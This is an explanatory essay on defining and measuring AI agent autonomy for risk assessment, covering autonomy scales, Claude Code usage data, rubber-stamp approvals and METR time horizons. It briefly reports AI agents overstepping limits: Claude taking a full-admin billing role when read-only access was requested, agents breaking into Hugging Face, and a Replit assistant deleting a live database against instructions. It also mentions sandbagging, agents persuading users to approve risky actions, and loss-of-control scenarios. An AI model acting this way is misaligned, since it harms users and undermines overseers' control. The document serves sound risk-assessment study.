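# General autonomy in AI systems and whether it can be measured for risk assessment

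## What it means to measure autonomy in an AI system

Autonomy in an AI system is, roughly, the ability to act without human involvement. Engineers have used the word for decades to describe spacecraft, drones and industrial robots. Developers, testers and regulators now apply it to software built on large language models, which can write code, browse the web and run commands on a computer. They tend to speak of it as a quantity, and of systems with more of it as needing more caution. But the word has several meanings, and a test that suits one may be a poor measure of the others.

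### Agents, and work that needs no person

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running a program, reading the error message, changing a line and running the program again. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model its tools, records what has happened so far and runs the loop that returns each result to the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

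Everyday usage of "agent" is looser, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition, even among the leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as systems that do tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model controls its own process and use of tools. Under OpenAI's definition, a program that checks with its user at every step is hardly an agent. Lassiter and Bent avoid this problem by treating autonomy as one of five dimensions on which a system can score high or low, separate from goal-directed behaviour. This is better for measurement because a system can then have very little autonomy and still count as an agent.

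Risk assessors care about autonomy because an autonomous system can work without people who would otherwise slow the work down and could stop it. Someone running a telephone fraud that needs fifty callers has to find fifty willing people, pay them and keep them quiet. If agents make the calls, the fraudster avoids that work, and there are no callers who might refuse or go to the police. The agents don't need goals of their own, because the fraudster supplies the goal. Autonomy also matters for accidents. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent's failures can do greater harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene. For example, an agent can delete files by mistake without anyone reviewing the command first, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot can ignore it.

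The gravest worry is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, tend to use their capabilities that way, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents, has widened its work along similar lines. It first concentrated on what agents can do on a computer, and more recently has also looked for ways to assess whether they might take actions no human intended. A single score for "autonomy" would have to inform judgements about both loss of control and the separate danger of AI providing cheap labour for fraudsters.

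### Measuring what nobody can observe directly

Psychologists met this problem long ago with intelligence. An examiner cannot see a child's intelligence, but infers it from how well the child repeats a string of digits backwards, explains a word or picks the missing piece of a pattern. A property inferred in this way is a construct. An operationalization is the rule that turns a construct into something countable, such as the number of pattern puzzles a child solves in twenty minutes. A task battery is a fixed set of different tasks whose results are combined into a score or a profile. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. For example, if a child takes the vocabulary questions in a second language, a low score may reflect the child's command of that language more than the child's intelligence.

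AI testing has the same structure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark (a standardised test for AI systems) into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claim that researchers then make. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. The link between any of these parts can be weak. For example, correct answers might show reasoning, or they might show that the model was trained on very similar problems.

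The difficulty of measuring autonomy starts with its definition. One tester might count the share of fifty programming jobs that an agent finishes with no human input. Another might time how long an agent runs before a person steps in. Both measures are reasonable, but they could rank two agents in opposite orders. Disputed definitions are common in AI testing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Most of the benchmarks (61.2%) also treated their subject as a composite of several abilities. This can be justified. In intelligence testing, for example, people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on the others. Whether the parts of autonomy are related in the same way would need to be checked.

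The comparison with a child at a desk also breaks down in a way that matters for safety. The examiner tests one person, who is usually trying, whereas an AI tester can give the same model different instructions, better tools or more computing time and get a different result each time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Elicitation is the effort testers make to raise performance to the level of competence. For example, if an agent fails a programming job only because it keeps formatting its file edits wrongly, a tester might supply a better editing tool and run the job again. A genuine success shows that the ability is there, but a failure gives limited reassurance that it is absent, because testers may not have found the right set-up yet. A model may also perform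 below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even perfect elicitation would measure only capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, and not propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. An agent may be able to delete a customer database but never do so unless someone tells it to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities and that, for lack of a proper formal model, the usual indicators of propensity only average some bias or tendency. Unlike capability, propensity can be too high or too low for a task. A person can be too cautious or not cautious enough, whereas more skill at arithmetic does not make an arithmetic question harder. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each test item an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Testers use instructions to shift the model's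 behaviour along a scale from −3 to +3, then compare its responses with the intervals to estimate its propensity.

Stopping to ask for help seems to be a propensity of this kind, because an agent can ask too often to be useful or too rarely to be safe. But the methods are new, and the first trial of this interval model covered four propensities, including risk aversion and introversion, none of which was a form of autonomy. A few lines of instruction can also change a propensity, so a measurement made under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

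A measurement has practical consequences when someone ties it to a threshold, a level of measured capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model to the public once it can break into a company network unaided. The definition of "unaided" then affects whether the developer can release the model.

### Two old senses and four current ones

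Roboticists were debating what autonomy means before the debate extended to language models. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists as its first myth the idea that autonomy is a single thing. It distinguishes two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is an entity's ability to take care of itself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. Neither guarantees the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more on their own than their operators let them do. A sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail because a mistake would have been so expensive. The paper calls this under-reliance, and it calls the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants, over-trust.

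A single scale of "levels of autonomy" is hard to apply when autonomy has two dimensions. A machine may be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation, which leaves its level unclear. Bradshaw and colleagues were responding to a 2012 report by a US Defense Science Board task force, which had reached a similar view on practical grounds and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the debate over definitions of levels.

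The pair of terms is still too coarse for AI agents. A rover's self-sufficiency was mostly competence at its job, but a person who lives independently also pays the rent, and an agent can be excellent at programming with no means of paying for the computer it runs on. Self-directedness has a similar ambiguity. Letting a rover choose its own path to a rock is one thing; a rover that set off for a destination nobody had chosen would be quite another. Bradshaw and colleagues do mention researchers for whom the generation of one's own goals is the defining mark of autonomy, but they file this view under self-sufficiency, where few people worried about AI would look for it. Splitting both terms gives four senses:

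- Freedom from supervision is how far a system acts without a person approving, steering or watching.
- End-to-end task ability is the ability to finish substantial work without needing a person along the way.
- Self-sufficiency, now in the narrower sense, is the ability to obtain what the system needs to keep running, such as money, computing power and copies of itself.
- Self-direction is the pursuit of goals that no person gave the system.

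Suppose a programmer asks an agent at six in the evening to rewrite a company's billing software in a newer language, turns off the prompts that ask for approval, and goes home. The agent has complete freedom from supervision until morning, however well or badly it works. If it encounters a missing file at seven and repeats the same failed command until dawn, it has shown very little end-to-end task ability. If it delivers working software by midnight, it has shown a lot. It is still not self-sufficient, because the company pays for the model and the machine, and the work ends when the money runs out. It also has not shown any self-direction, because every step served the programmer's request. It would show self-direction if it began copying the customer list for a goal nobody had given it, and it could do that whether or not it had finished the billing software.

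If the programmer instead stays at the desk and approves every command, the agent has almost no freedom from supervision but is just as good at programming. Real users also vary in how closely they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions.

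### Model, agent or deployment

That rise in automatic approval has at least as much to do with users' habits as with the model, so it matters whether "autonomous" describes the model, the agent (the model in a particular scaffold), or the deployment (the agent in use by particular people, with particular permissions, on particular work). Anthropic applies the term to the deployment, and says autonomy emerges from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design together. Bradshaw and colleagues had argued much the same about robots. For them, autonomy describes how machine, work and situation interact, and is not a "widget" that an engineer can install. Their example is a household thermostat, which works well on its own in a house but was never designed to work outdoors in Antarctica.

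In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They hold that autonomy can vary while capability stays fixed. By their definition, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has high autonomy, while a far more capable agent that seeks its user's approval at every step has low autonomy.

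This argument is convincing for freedom from supervision, which depends on how people have arranged things. It is much less convincing for end-to-end task ability, which belongs to the model and its scaffold. Removing supervision does not make a weak model able to rewrite billing software. Supervision affects only how much of the model's ability people see. Self-sufficiency lies somewhere between, since it depends both on the agent's skill and on outside conditions, such as whether a cloud company will rent a server to a customer it cannot identify. Self-direction is largely a propensity, so a claim about it has to specify the instructions and circumstances under which the model showed it.

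Two figures for Anthropic's models show how easily the levels get mixed up. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic points out that these figures aren't directly comparable, for two reasons. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human would need for it, while Anthropic measures elapsed time, and a fast model may finish a long human task quickly. METR also tested with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, whereas Claude Code users interrupt the agent and it stops to ask them questions. Anthropic's figure therefore describes a population of deployments, including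 users' habits, while METR's describes an agent under test.

Which of these an assessor needs depends on the decision. Usage data suit a company that wants to know how closely its customers are watching their agents now. A developer about to release a new model has no such data yet, and has to consider that other people will build new scaffolds and remove approval steps. For that developer, a test score from one scaffold is at best a lower bound on what the model can do, and the record of how cautiously people used its predecessor is a poor guide to the most it could do.

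## Autonomy as working without human supervision

Researchers judge whether an agent works without supervision by looking at different things. Feng and colleagues look at how far the developer designed the agent to act without its user, while Anthropic looks at how independently it operates in use. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance, which an agent could have but never exercise. For example, an agent that asks permission before every command has little autonomy by design, but it has a great deal in use if its user always says yes without reading. Neither fact shows how capable the agent is of operating without guidance.

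### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their scale on what the agent leaves for the user to do. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. This definition suits their interest in multi-agent systems, but it is too broad for risk assessment, because there may be no person able to stop an agent that answers only to another agent.

To show that the level can change while everything else stays the same, they describe one agent five times. Each time, it uses the same model and can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's own computer. The user always asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT was released in 2022.

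At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the work with the agent in the background. For example, the agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and offers to complete a line of code when the user is charting a dataset. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. For example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant* and may lose that option. The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice, such as which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but only by sending it comments.

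At level 4 the user is an *approver*, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. To decide the format of the final report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a bullet-pointed document and asks for a yes or no. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other way to influence the agent.

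Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, so they need a test that places agents on the scale. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, they class it as level 5. If it falls short, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions, then by giving advice, and so on down the scale. The least help the agent needs to reach the threshold determines its level.

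This would produce a useful number, but it wouldn't measure autonomy as they defined it. Suppose a developer builds the research agent to consult its user about every reference, even though it would do just as well alone. The agent is level 3 by design, but the evaluation could class it as level 5. A poor agent that a developer ships with no approval steps would be level 5 by design and perhaps level 2 on the test. The procedure measures how little help an agent needs, which is end-to-end task ability. Recording how often the agent asks for help when help is available would be closer to the definition.

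### Reading the code instead of running the agent

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) also treat autonomy as a matter of design in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. They read the scaffold's code without running the agent, which is inexpensive and can't cause an accident. They tried this on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One of its settings controls human input and has three values. On "always", the agent seeks input from a person after every step. On "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and on "never", it doesn't wait for anyone. A rater can learn something about the agent's supervision from this setting alone.

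Cihon and colleagues score an agent on five attributes, each with three levels. Two attributes concern impact (what the agent could do), and three concern oversight (how people could follow and direct it).

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Runs any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
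| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the interaction |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs |

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. By consensus, they judged that seven never consulted the user and eight could run any code. Agreement between the raters was fairly good overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, because developers can add tools or bring in a second framework, and a rater may miss them. This is a serious weakness in a method meant for risk assessment, where mistakes about what an agent can do matter most.

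Impact is also an odd part of a measure of autonomy, because an agent that can only chat scores low on actions even if nobody monitors it. Cihon and colleagues include impact to inform judgements about risk. They report the five scores separately, so a reader who cares only about supervision can ignore the first two rows.

Inspecting an agent's code without running it can miss some aspects of human supervision. In AutoGen, one agent can consult the user while directing sub-agents that never consult anyone. A rater who checks only for a human in the loop will find one and could miss the unsupervised sub-agents. The rater may also see from the code that a log exists, but not whether anyone reads it. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and they don't have a general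 answer. The answer probably depends on what the clicks do. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it doesn't capture how the user and agent interact.

These problems matter less for the finding that developers who built on AutoGen mostly kept its default oversight settings. An exception was Composio, an application that consistently overrode the default of running an agent's code in a container, which keeps the code from altering the host machine. So the people who choose a framework's defaults decide much of the autonomy of agents that others build with it.

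### What users do

Usage records show behaviour that code inspection misses. Anthropic's February 2026 study used millions of interactions from two sources. The first was Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, though people use the product overwhelmingly for programming. The second was the company's API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents on its models. The API data covered a much wider range of work, but Anthropic could see only one action at a time.

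Most uninterrupted work in Claude Code is short. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases. If ability alone were responsible, turn length should have jumped whenever a better model came out. This suggests that ability was not the only cause, though users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also make the rise smoother.

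Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. An assessor who had only the approval figures would therefore overestimate how much supervision had disappeared. But the interruptions may not be the kind of supervision a risk assessor hopes for, because stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons for them. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

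On the programming interface, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper bound because Claude, which Anthropic used to classify the actions, sometimes detected a person where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex work, at 67% of actions compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the work that is hardest to follow tends to get the least supervision.

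A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical instruction led to about five actions when it came from a novice and about twelve when it came from an expert. Experts also bring different work. After controlling for the kind and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions, or roughly 40% in all. The study excluded non-interactive use, so it provides little evidence about the least supervised agents.

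These numbers are better evidence of how much users trust models than of what models can do. Users with access to the same models give them different amounts of freedom, and individual users give them more over time. Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people allow them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". That may well be true, but part of the argument compares turn length with METR's estimates, which measure something else. Usage data also can't show whether users are right to trust the models as much as they do.

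### An unread approval and a thermostat

Some later figures suggest that much of the remaining supervision is nominal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. These approvals aren't necessarily careless, since most commands are harmless and the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, showed each of them a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more others. Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so real users may do better. Even if they refused three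 times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

A user who approves everything unread is a hard case for any definition based on design. The agent asks before acting, so it is level 4 at most, but nobody is supervising it. Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an open problem. They also remark that an agent that can earn money unaided poses similar risks to one that needs only a simple approval from its user. This weakens their position more than they seem to acknowledge, because counting approval steps does not measure supervision if users can approve actions without checking them. A better measure would be the probability that a person stops an action that should be stopped, which the experiment with the paid testers estimated for one kind of action.

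A thermostat raises the opposite difficulty. Once someone has set the temperature, it switches the boiler on and off for months without human approval, so by this definition it is more autonomous than a coding agent that stops for approval. The definition is right that the thermostat works without supervision, but nobody worries about this because a thermostat can do only one thing. Freedom from supervision therefore doesn't measure risk on its own, since risk also depends on what the system can do and where it does it.

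### Levels of autonomy in unmanned vehicles

Engineers of unmanned vehicles faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which grades a vehicle on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from human operators. Cihon and colleagues quote the 2005 version, in which a fully autonomous system is one expected to accomplish its mission "within a defined scope, without human intervention". The other two axes distinguish between machines that are equally independent. A thermostat would score high on independence but close to zero on mission complexity and environmental difficulty. A truck that circles an empty test track and a truck that finds its way through a ruined town may both run without an operator, but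 the second would score far higher on environmental difficulty.

The three scores are informative when kept separate. Combining them into a single level is a problem because there is no natural way to decide how much rougher the terrain must be to offset closer attention from the operator.

In 2012 a Defense Science Board task force urged the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy. It thought levels drew attention to the computer, when success depended on how the computer and its operator shared the work. It also objected that assigning a vehicle a level suggests it stays at that level for a whole mission. But an operator can let a drone's computer fly while still deciding where to point the camera, which puts the drone at two levels at once.

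The second objection applies to AI agents almost unchanged. On Anthropic's figures, the average Claude Code user is close to an operator in planning and close to an observer in execution within the same session, so no single level describes the user's role. The complaint about attention to the computer is weaker against Feng and colleagues, who define every level by the user's role. Their certificates would also state only a maximum level, which remains true if the agent moves between lower levels. The task force's reasons are therefore strong objections to using a level to describe how an agent works, but much weaker objections to using one to limit what it may do.

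### Whether autonomy is the deployer's choice

If the level depends on approval steps and the user's habits, autonomy is arguably not a property of a model at all. Feng and colleagues lean towards this view, as does Anthropic. Anthropic notes that Morris and colleagues, who proposed a scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence, also treat autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. On this view, a developer cannot report a model's autonomy, because it depends on how customers use the model.

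From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans started in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action, unless the user had chosen another default. Those sessions needed less human approval than before, even though the model had not changed. Supervision as a whole may not have become weaker, because the human approvals seem to have caught few problems.

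However, an agent's ability limits how much autonomy people can workably give it. A company can remove every approval step for a weak agent, but it will soon restore them if the agent keeps producing broken software. Feng and colleagues partly accept this when they say that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks, which implies that it can't usefully do so on hard ones. Anthropic's records of its own staff are also consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff were presumably also getting better at using it, so improvements in the model probably don't explain the whole change. Still, a developer who knows that a model has become much more reliable has good reason to expect people to supervise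 it less.

Ability and permission are hard to separate, even on scales carefully designed by experts. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. At 4, the AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it completes the whole task with little or no human involvement. A task could move from 4 to 5 either because the AI improved or because the person stopped checking its work.

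Anthropic used this scale to rate its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. *AI is now building AI*, by the journalist Raj, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was not fully autonomous in any area that the company measured. The absence of any 5s could mean that Claude still needs supervision, or that Anthropic is unwilling to remove it. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which, and the two explanations have very different implications for a less cautious company.

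The model also affects how much human involvement there is. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Two models in the same scaffold, with the same permissions and the same user, could therefore prompt different amounts of human involvement. That difference would come from the models, though it would reflect their propensities rather than their abilities.

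An agent may also take more freedom than anyone gave it. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check caught the mismatch. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The approval steps would still be in place, and the agent would look supervised in both the code and the usage records.

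## Autonomy as finishing long tasks and recovering from errors

An agent can act without human approval and still need human help whenever a task goes wrong. Assessing dangerous capabilities therefore also means asking how much work the agent can finish without help. METR built an example evaluation protocol around this question in March 2024. The protocol covers AI systems that can carry out substantive harmful tasks from beginning to end "without humans being the bottleneck".

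The word "bottleneck" allows for some human involvement. An agent that needs a human signature on a delivery still qualifies if it can find and hire someone to sign. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) describes similar cases from Andon Labs, a company he co-founded that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agents running a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café worked out that they needed staff, posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates by phone and hired people.

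As in the telephone fraud, the system doesn't need a goal of its own. METR's protocol says the instigator can be a person who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and instructs or retrains the model to do harm. But a model that gives excellent advice to someone making a biological weapon may have little autonomy in this sense, and METR says its protocol would miss this danger.

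### METR's score, step by step

METR's protocol grades tasks by how long they take a person with the relevant expertise. Level L tasks take between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, so tasks at each level take about four times as long as those at the level below. The table shows METR's example tasks, with two of the imaginary agents METR uses to explain the scoring.

| Level | Human time | Example task | Agent A | Agent B |
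| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Very quick research question | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–16 minutes | Small debugging problem | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 16–64 minutes | Fix problems on a Linux server | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a phishing site with a login page and an email | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 | 0.3 |
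| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm and turn a network into a botnet | 0 | 0.2 |

The tester runs the agent on every task, averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. The total is the agent's own level, also written L, and the formula H = 4^L / 60 converts it into hours. For example, an agent that completes every task in levels 0 to 2 and none above has a total of 3, which converts to 4^3 = 64 minutes, the upper limit of level 2. When an agent fails some shorter tasks and completes some longer ones, the formula gives the task length at which those failures and successes balance.

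Agent A's success rates add up to 3.34, so its score is 4^3.34 minutes, or about 1.7 hours. Agent B's add up to 3.7, so its score is 4^3.7 minutes, or about 2.8 hours. B therefore looks more capable, although it fails three in ten of the jobs that take a person around ten minutes.

METR says that testers who see a profile like B's should assume the combined score misrepresents what the agent can do. An agent that can sometimes complete a month-long task should almost never fail a ten-minute one. The easy failures may have another cause, such as a faulty tool, in which case 2.8 hours is too low. Or the hard successes may be spurious, perhaps because the model saw the solutions in training, in which case 2.8 hours is too high. The score also depends heavily on a few hard tasks. METR had only one or two tasks in the two highest levels, and these contribute 0.5 to B's total. Without them, B's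 total falls to 3.2 and its score to 1.4 hours, below A's.

METR considered counting a task as within an agent's reach if the agent completed it even once, but decided to use average success instead. One reason was that a single lucky run is a noisy measure. The other was that METR was concerned about agents accumulating resources and becoming hard to shut down, and most of its tasks are routine steps that an agent would have to perform dependably to do that. An agent that completes each step only 10% of the time has almost no chance of completing a plan that requires dozens of them.

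The protocol was meant to support decisions about safeguards, but METR offered only one threshold for them, a score of one hour, which it called very conservative. If an agent scored below that, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, deploying or moderately scaling up the model would bring more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR didn't feel able to defend a fuller mapping from scores to safeguards.

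The tasks themselves were one reason for caution. In the resources published with the protocol, METR conceded that they were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and measured something more like an ability to do professional engineering and research unaided. The phishing site and botnet tasks have an obvious criminal use, but the duplicate payments task doesn't. A high score therefore shows broad competence, and someone still has to explain how that competence could lead to a particular harm.

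### From the score to the time horizon

A year later, METR replaced this sum with a fitted curve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take humans between one second and 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then ran each agent about eight times per task and recorded each run as a success or failure.

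For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes.

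An agent works dependably only on tasks much shorter than its horizon, a limit that readers can easily miss. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its horizon. With a typical factor of five, an agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed on four in five tasks that take a person 24 minutes, and on one in five that take ten hours. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the agent would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

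An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take humans. People also mistake it for the length of time an agent can be left alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, explicitly rejects that reading. An agent with a five-hour horizon might need only an hour for a task that takes a human five. It might also run for twenty hours on a task beyond its ability and produce nothing useful.

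Even as a scale of difficulty, human time depends on who is timed. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make repairs to METR's own code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The same agent would therefore have a much shorter horizon if METR timed experienced insiders.

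The curve improves on the 2024 sum because it also gives a second number, β, that can reveal an unusual profile. Agent B's curve, for example, would be unusually shallow. But anyone who reads only the headline horizon misses this, as a reader of the old score would have. By May 2026, METR was also cautioning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR also doesn't count a collection of separate short tasks as one long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. In this kind of work, an early mistake can do damage later.

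### How errors add up

If a job has 100 necessary steps and an agent performs each one correctly 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the agent also notices and repairs nine out of every ten errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and its chance of finishing the job rises to about 90%. Its chance would be the same if it made one-tenth as many errors and repaired none of them.

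This simple model is part of METR's case for measuring difficulty by length. If unreliability is the main limit on agents, longer tasks give them more chances to fail, and their success rate should decline as the time a human needs for the task increases. But the model assumes that the steps are independent, so that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at any other. It also assumes that every error is equally repairable and that a repair restores the job completely.

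METR's data contradict the independence assumption in at least two ways. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR found it was between a quarter and a sixth as long. Repeated runs of the same task contradict the assumption more clearly. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. METR now runs each task six times, and if each run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would come out as all successes or all failures.

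GPT-5 therefore seems to have lacked something that the impossible third of tasks required, such as knowledge or a technique, so repairing random slips would not have helped. Chance still matters elsewhere. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. The study set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so some of the variation came from less obvious sources, such as how busy the servers were.

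Errors can also cause further errors. If an agent wrongly concludes that a file has been saved, all its later work may be wasted, even if it performs every step correctly. Some errors can't be repaired by the time the agent discovers them. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Debugging can't restore deleted data without a backup.

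Recovery is the ability to return, without human help, to a state from which the task can still succeed. The agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, find out what, and do something different. An agent fails at the first step if it reports success when its program doesn't run, and at the last if it notices that a command has failed but keeps repeating it.

METR designed its 2024 tasks to exercise recovery along with reasoning and exploration, but it did not score recovery separately. The best direct evidence from its work is a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, who read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model released about a year later, and sorted them by cause. They attributed 12 of GPT-4's failures to repeating failed actions, but only two of o1's. They attributed 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's to abandoning the task too early.

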